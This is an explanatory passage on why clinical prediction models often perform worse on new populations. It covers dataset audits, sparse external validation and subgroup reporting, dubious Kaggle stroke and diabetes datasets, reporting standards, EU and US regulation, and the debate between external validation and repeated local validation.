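H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty left after learning the attribute A. If a share p of images show cancer, the uncertainty in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Suppose half the images come from a cancer clinic where 60% show cancer, and half from a general clinic where 20% do. Overall, 40% show cancer, so the uncertainty is 0.97 bits. Knowing the clinic reduces it to an average of 0.85 bits, so the clinic provides 0.12 bits of information about the diagnosis.

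Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The most suspicious attributes describe the photograph, and the usual checks by age and sex would not have found them. Image height and width probably indicate which camera or clinic an image came from, and they remained detectable even after the researchers resized all the images to the same dimensions. To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial attribute that was equally informative and fully detectable. In the worst case, a model that relied on it could lose about 0.2 in AUC.

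In 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. In a third dataset, made up of doctors' notes, medical specialty was more informative than race or sex about two of three kinds of stigmatizing language. But specialty can be a proxy for race and sex, because all the obstetric patients were women and about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black.

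A dataset can have a low score and still be inadequate for a group. Skin colour has a utility of zero whenever the same share of lesions is cancerous at every skin colour, even if only ten of the images show dark skin. The tool also does not show whether an attribute is informative because disease really is more common in one group or because doctors missed it in another, which was the problem with the chest X-rays. Researchers can use it to find shortcuts, but they still need subgroup tests and reliable labels.

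An audit can cover only the attributes that researchers record, and some researchers pay little attention even to sex. Hartmann (2026), in *Präzise*, interviews Dana Mahr and Nora Weinberger of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology about their review of 31 studies of digital twins, which are computer models of individual patients used to try out treatments. More than a third of the studies never mention sex or gender, and only two make it a basis of their design. The review covers study design, so it does not show how much less accurate the resulting models are for women.

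Weinberger adds that the measuring device is sometimes at fault. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, systematically read too high in Black people. If a dataset contains only the oximeter's readings, neither an audit nor more records from Black patients will reveal the error. Researchers would have to compare the readings with direct measurements of blood oxygen.

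## How often models are tested on other populations, and what standards and laws require

The tests described so far are unusual. Most developers publish a health-prediction model without testing it on another population, and nobody tests it later.

### Hypertension models

*Prognostic Models for Incident Hypertension* (Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo, 2026) combines six systematic reviews of models that predict whether someone with normal blood pressure will develop high blood pressure. The reviews describe 162 models, but the researchers could tell whether an external validation existed for only 94 of them. Of those 94, 21 (22%) had been externally validated. The counts for each type of model below are the only ones that fit the published percentages and totals.

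| Type of model | Externally validated | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional statistics | 18 of 66 | 27.3% |
| Machine learning | 2 of 23 | 8.7% |
| Genetic scores | 1 of 5 | 20.0% |

With so few machine-learning models, the gap between the first two rows could be partly chance. Machine-learning models are also newer, so other researchers have had less time to test them.

The true share of externally validated models across the whole field may be lower than 22%, because Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo left out any review in which no model had been externally validated. If none of the 68 models without information on external validation had been validated either, the share would be 13%. The six reviews also searched for studies only up to December 2022, so the figures leave out later studies.

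When researchers tested a hypertension model on another population, its AUC was typically 0.05 to 0.10 lower than in the original study. The traditional models had an average AUC of 0.78, so a model with that AUC would lose 18% to 36% of its advantage over random guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5. Overfitting and a narrower case mix probably account for some of the loss, as in the earlier examples.

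The Framingham hypertension score, from a long-running study in Massachusetts, has had 17 external validations, far more than any other model. Its AUC ranged from 0.537, barely better than guessing, to 0.840. Most of the tests took place in Europe, one was in Brazil and none was in Africa, so a doctor in Lima or Lagos would find almost no evidence of how well the score works for patients like their own.

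Studies reported calibration even less often, for only 24 of the 162 models. External validations tended to find that the models overestimated risk. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo found no study of whether using any of the models improved patients' health.

Reviews of other conditions report very different rates of external validation. *Harnessing data science to control non-communicable diseases in Africa* found it in 17% of studies, and *Transforming hypoglycemia prediction in adult type 1 diabetes* found it in 44%. In *Machine learning-based risk prediction models for type 2 diabetes in primary care*, only one study had tested earlier models on an independent population. Some reviews count studies and others count models, so their percentages are not strictly comparable.

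### Where obesity models come from

*Accuracy of Using Weight and Length in Children under 24 mo* (Boncyk, Leroy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 studies that used information from a child's first two years to predict overweight or obesity at ages 3 to 7. Seven were from the United States, four from the United Kingdom, and one each from New Zealand, Israel and Thailand. Of these countries, the researchers classed only Thailand as low- or middle-income, though Asia and Africa together have nearly three quarters of the world's overweight children under five.

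Three of the 14 studies in the review included an external validation, and all three tested the model in the country where it was built. The review does not list the tests of the Finnish birth model in Italy and Massachusetts or of the SLOPE models in Bradford, so models have been tested on other populations slightly more often than these counts suggest.

One of the three shows that populations can differ greatly within one country. A New Zealand model predicts obesity at age 4 or 5 from the parents' BMIs, birth weight, smoking in pregnancy and the infant's weight gain. Its developers tested it on two other groups of New Zealand children, one of them from Pacific Islands families.

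| | Original children | Obesity-prevention study | Pacific Islands families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 1,731 | 383 | 135 |
| Later obese | 15.8% | 7.0% | 51.1% |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 74% | 87% |
| Specificity | 71% | 72% | 38% |
| Flagged children who became obese | 30% | 17% | 59% |

The model had its highest AUC for the Pacific children, although the confidence interval is wide (0.71 to 0.90). But it flagged 62% of the Pacific children who did not become obese, compared with 29% of such children in the original group. If the threshold was the same, this is probably because Pacific children generally had higher predicted risks, so many more of them exceeded it. A clinic serving these families would need a different threshold even if the model ranked their children well.

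Boncyk and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence about such models in poorer countries and that existing ones are not suited to mass screening. *Can artificial intelligence revolutionize healthcare in the Global South?* (Hussain, Bresnahan and Zhuang, 2025) reviews 24 studies of health AI in general and concludes that tools trained on data from rich countries need recalibration before poorer countries use them. The anaemia and body-fat results suggest that recalibration will be enough in some cases but not others.

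Many papers can also share one narrow source of data, so *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* distinguished studies that had their own patients from those that reused a public dataset. If ten papers report high accuracy on the same dataset, they provide no independent confirmation that a model works for anyone else.

### Subgroup results for commercial products

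Hospitals already use commercial AI products on patients. Walston, Takita and colleagues examined 545 published studies of 252 such products for radiology in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (June 2026).

Of the 545 studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age group, or race or ethnicity. Only 77 also gave the product's performance for those groups, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. More than half of the products (135) had only one study of any kind, so a buyer usually can't find a missing subgroup result in another paper.

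Neither newer studies nor studies funded by the manufacturer were clearly more likely to report subgroup results. The search ended in November 2024 and covered only published work. Manufacturers may have shown regulators subgroup results that they have not made public.

Walston and colleagues calculated how bad a hidden result could be. If a product's overall sensitivity is S and a group makes up a share x of the patients, the lowest possible sensitivity for the group is

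S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x

The formula assumes the extreme case in which every missed patient belongs to the group. For a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84%, where 47% of patients are women, it gives a sensitivity of 66% for women. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, the result is below zero, so the product could miss every ill person in the group and still have an overall sensitivity of 84%. Strictly, x should be the group's share of the ill patients, because sensitivity is measured only in them. The formula shows how low a group's sensitivity could be given the overall figure, and is not evidence that any product is this unequal.

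Publishing subgroup results would not always help, because many studies are too small to measure accuracy precisely in each group. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, a study needs about 139 ill people in each group. If 10% of the people tested have tuberculosis, the study needs to test about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. Walston and colleagues estimate that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets may be too small to compare the sexes.

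Other fields of medicine have similar gaps. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 96 of 268 studies reported race, ethnicity or ancestry. The share was 46% in 2020 and 35% in 2023, with no steady trend in between.

### Two datasets with no known population

Researchers can fill in a missing subgroup result later if someone knows who the patients were. Nobody seems to know this for two popular datasets on stroke and diabetes. Both are on Kaggle, a Google-owned website where anyone can upload data for others to practise on.

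Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, checked both datasets against nine items on the origin of data from the TRIPOD+AI reporting checklist. The uploaders had not said when, where, why or how the data were collected. Both datasets scored 0 out of 9, according to a statement from the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026), where several of the researchers work. The obesity web survey would score much higher because its origin is documented.

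The files also look suspicious. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, they contain thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values, which is rare in real hospital data. Neither sign proves fabrication. Two real people can have identical records if a dataset contains only a few coarse facts about each, and someone may have deleted the incomplete records. But an innocent explanation would have to come from whoever collected the data, and no such account exists.

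Gibson and colleagues found 125 published studies that had used one of these datasets to build prediction models. Papers gave incompatible accounts of where the same stroke data came from. Retraction Watch reports that two papers named clinics in Bangladesh, while others credited clinical volunteers or electronic records from the consulting firm McKinsey.

The models have spread beyond the research literature:

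- Three had evidence of use in clinical practice. Papers mention plans for a hospital in Indonesia, deployment in a local heart clinic and a successful diagnosis of a stroke.
- One appears in a patent for a medical device.
- Eleven others became tools for a computer or phone, and two stroke calculators were still online when The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* appeared.
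- Review articles cited the models 86 times, or more precisely, 86 reviews cited at least one of them.

It is unclear how many patients the models affected or whether the models harmed anyone, but about two thirds of the stroke papers and four fifths of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations.

Most methods for adapting a model to a new place can't be used if the training population is unknown. For example, if nobody knows where the people in a dataset lived or how their strokes were diagnosed, nobody can judge whether the usual correction for how common strokes are would work in another country. Testing the model on a random split of the data doesn't help either, because copies of the same record can end up in both the training and test sets.

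When Gibson and his doctoral supervisor, Barnett, raised concerns about a paper, its corresponding author, Naeem Ramzan, defended using the dataset by pointing to 25 other articles based on it and calling it "a commonly accepted resource" for experiments. Those articles would lend his defence some support if the earlier researchers had verified the data, but they had the same file and lacked the same information. *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper in April 2026 because its authors could not establish the data's source or accuracy.

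Kaggle's defence is more reasonable. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that synthetic data are legitimate for developing and comparing methods, and that the site does not intend such datasets as evidence for medical decisions. A researcher does not need real patient data to check whether a program runs. It becomes a problem when a paper presents the result as a medical finding, which is easier to do when the file is not labelled as real or synthetic.

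Journals had retracted seven of the 125 papers (under 6%) by July 2026. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that the stroke dataset was still available and that researchers were still using it. One new preprint cites the data's use in more than 100 articles as a reason for choosing it, a figure taken from the work that had called the data unreliable.

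Kaggle removed a different dataset, a collection of face photographs that supposedly showed people who had had a stroke. It included celebrities and people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis with a different cause. Barnett had complained to Kaggle that the collection was scientifically worthless, but the site took it down only after a dental journal objected that it owned some of the photographs.

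No one knows how common such datasets are, since Gibson and colleagues chose two that already looked doubtful. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out. Other evidence suggests the problem is wider. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) found duplicates, vague licences and missing descriptions among medical image datasets on Kaggle and similar sites. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (November 2026) described more than a dozen papers that seem to rely on fingerprint images with no record of anyone's blood type.

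### What reporting standards would ask of an obesity model

The checklist that Gibson and colleagues used is the main international standard for papers about prediction models. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that such a paper should contain, whether the model is a simple regression or a neural network. Several items concern the population, and the table applies some of these to a model trained on the obesity web survey.

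| What the paper should report | For the obesity web survey |
|---|---|
| The source of the data and how representative they are | How the creators found respondents, and how these differ from the public in each country |
| Dates, and the number and location of centres | When the questionnaire was online, and how many replies came from each city |
| How the outcome was defined, and whether the method was the same for all groups | That respondents typed in their own height and weight, and how the cut-offs applied to teenagers |
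| Any method for balancing the classes, and any recalibration afterwards | That SMOTE created 77% of the records, and how the researchers corrected the probabilities |
| Differences between the training and test data | None for a random split; for a test in India, differences in age, obesity rate and BMI cut-offs |
| Performance in key subgroups, with confidence intervals | Separate results for women and men and for each age group, from real records only |

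Researchers who followed the TRIPOD+AI checklist would have to disclose most of the weaknesses that readers of the obesity papers now have to work out for themselves. But TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting, so a team could comply by stating that their respondents were unrepresentative and that they had not tested the model elsewhere.

Many papers omit information that the TRIPOD+AI checklist asks for. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* applied the checklist to 36 studies. Sixteen described how the training and test data differed, and one discussed health inequalities between groups. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found low compliance overall, and lower compliance for machine-learning models than for traditional ones. That comparison is not quite fair, because the study judged the machine-learning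 papers by TRIPOD+AI and the others by an older checklist that asks for less.

Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) wrote a second tool, *PROBAST+AI*, for judging a study's quality. It is meant for people who review models or decide whether to use them. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, which used the tool, it covers the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. An obesity model tested on records that SMOTE had generated from its training data would rate poorly on the analysis, because reviewers check for leakage there.

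Reviewers using PROBAST+AI also rate a model's applicability, meaning how well its participants, predictors and outcome match the use they have in mind, separately from the quality of the research. A well-conducted study of Finnish newborns could have a low risk of bias and still raise serious concerns about applicability for a clinic in Peru. The reverse is also common. In *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and prognosis of leprosy, leishmaniasis, and schistosomiasis*, 90% of the evaluations had a high risk of bias, but 83% raised little concern about applicability.

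The STANDING Together recommendations on health datasets, published by Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, are for both the people who create health data and those who build models from them. *Data Fit for Health Equity* reports that more than 350 people from 58 countries took part in drafting and voting on the recommendations.

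A dataset's creators should describe its limitations, including who is missing and why. For the web survey, they would state that people without internet access could not reply. Developers should then look for groups that the model might harm and check how well it works for them. An obvious check for MOFit, the Indian-designed website, is whether a model trained on Latin Americans misclassifies Indians.

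All three documents are voluntary unless a journal, funder or hospital requires them. Gibson and colleagues want journals and data repositories to require reports of a dataset's origin.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made some of these expectations law. Article 10 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the data used to train and test "high-risk" systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used.

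The law also requires datasets to account for features particular to the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the system will operate, as far as its purpose requires. Developers must also document where their data came from, check them for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and identify gaps. A company that built a stroke model on the Kaggle file would have great difficulty documenting the data's origin.

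The Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative". Developers can meet the standard by combining several datasets, so a model for Spain would not need an entirely Spanish dataset. Under Article 42, the law presumes that a system meets the requirement about setting if its developer trained and tested it on data that reflect that setting. This favours local data. The British body-fat equation has been tested in Spain but was trained on British data, so a developer would probably have to rely on the test results instead of the presumption.

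Whether an obesity model counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. Software that informs a doctor's diagnosis or treatment is usually a medical device that needs approval from an outside body, and AI in such devices is high-risk. A website that offers lifestyle advice may not be a medical device. Article 10 therefore might not cover MOFit, even though it would cover a hospital tool that used the same model.

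The original start date for AI in medical devices was 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025 it proposed applying most of the high-risk requirements to medical devices only through later rules made under medical-device law. With either start date, Article 10 does not yet bind medical-device makers in December 2026.

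Until then, approval in Europe still follows the existing rules for devices. Walston and colleagues point out that a CE mark, the sign of approval, shows that a product works for its intended purpose but not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups. They say the same of approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### The position in the United States

The United States has no federal law with a general duty like the one in Article 10. The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device, and in January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI in such devices. In the draft, the agency recommends that developers test on data that represent the intended patients and report results for subgroups, but guidance of this kind is not binding.

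As in Europe, US regulation depends partly on a product's stated purpose. The FDA generally does not regulate low-risk products that promote a healthy weight, but this exemption does not cover products that claim to diagnose or treat obesity. Two websites could therefore run the same model on the same unrepresentative data, and only the one that claimed to diagnose obesity would face a review.

A 2024 federal anti-discrimination rule requires health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. This requirement took effect in May 2025. Another federal rule required makers of certified health-record software to tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including how the developers tested them. In December 2025 the health department proposed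 dropping that requirement, saying it burdened companies.

Much of the checking therefore falls to buyers. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a researcher named Ordóñez advises clinics to ask sellers how a trial defined success, whether its participants resembled the clinic's own patients and whom it excluded. A third of the radiology trials his team examined excluded pregnant women, and nearly all excluded children. The team proposes requiring developers to test on diverse data and report demographics before the FDA clears a device.

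### External validation or repeated local testing

Researchers disagree about which test a model should have to pass. The traditional test is external validation by a team at another site, after which others may treat the model as validated. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that recurring local validation should replace it, with each hospital testing a model on its own patients before using it and continuing to test it afterwards.

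The case for local testing is that good results in one place are weak evidence of how a model will perform in another, as with the accuracy of the Framingham score and the fairness of the chest X-ray models. Results also go out of date, as EuroSCORE's calibration did. Collins and colleagues take a similar view in the TRIPOD+AI statement, repeating the title of Van Calster's paper, "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model". They prefer the word "evaluation", which doesn't suggest that a model's performance is settled.

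The main argument on the other side is that most clinics have too few patients. A basic local test compares the number of people who develop a condition with the number that the model predicted. If a share p of patients develop it and there are n cases, the 95% margin of error on that ratio is roughly

1.96 × √((1 − p) / n)

A clinic that sees 2,000 patients a year, 5% of whom develop the condition, has 100 cases and a margin of error of about 19%. It could detect that a model predicts twice the true risk, but not that the prediction is 10% too high. For a minority who make up a tenth of the patients, there are 10 cases a year and the margin is about 60%. Collecting the 200 cases suggested for a calibration curve would take two years for the whole clinic and twenty years for the minority. Researchers can collect enough cases much sooner by pooling data from many hospitals.

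Shared testing is also faster and cheaper. *Feasibility and evaluation of a large-scale external validation approach for patient-level prediction* describes a network of institutions that store their records in a common format. Its members tested existing stroke models on nine databases at five sites within two months, and found that the models did not predict stroke well in older women with an irregular heartbeat. Without shared testing, many hospitals would have had to discover this separately. Small clinics in poor countries, where models are most likely to fit badly, would be the least able to run their own tests.

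Local testing is also harder once a model is in use, because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 people will become seriously ill without treatment, and treatment prevents 30 of those cases. Only 70 people become ill, so the model appears to overestimate risk. If the hospital recalibrates the model to predict lower risk, fewer people will qualify for the treatment that prevented those cases. Hospitals can avoid this by first running the model without showing doctors its output, but they cannot do so indefinitely.

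A hospital that tests an imported model on its own patients is carrying out an external validation, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether a test elsewhere can replace the local one. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo think it cannot. They want every setting to validate existing hypertension models, and recalibrate them if necessary, before routine use, but they reject the idea that every region needs a new model. Cabitza and Jurman (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, call for both external validation and monitoring after a model goes into use.

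Requiring both local tests and tests in many places seems right, because results from many places show how much local testing matters. A health service that knew only the British body-fat equation's average calibration across 19 countries might skip a local test that it would run if it knew how much calibration differed between countries. Data from about 100 children would be enough to correct that equation locally, but testing a model that predicts a rare disease takes far more people, so a small clinic would do better to pool its records with similar clinics nearby than to test alone.
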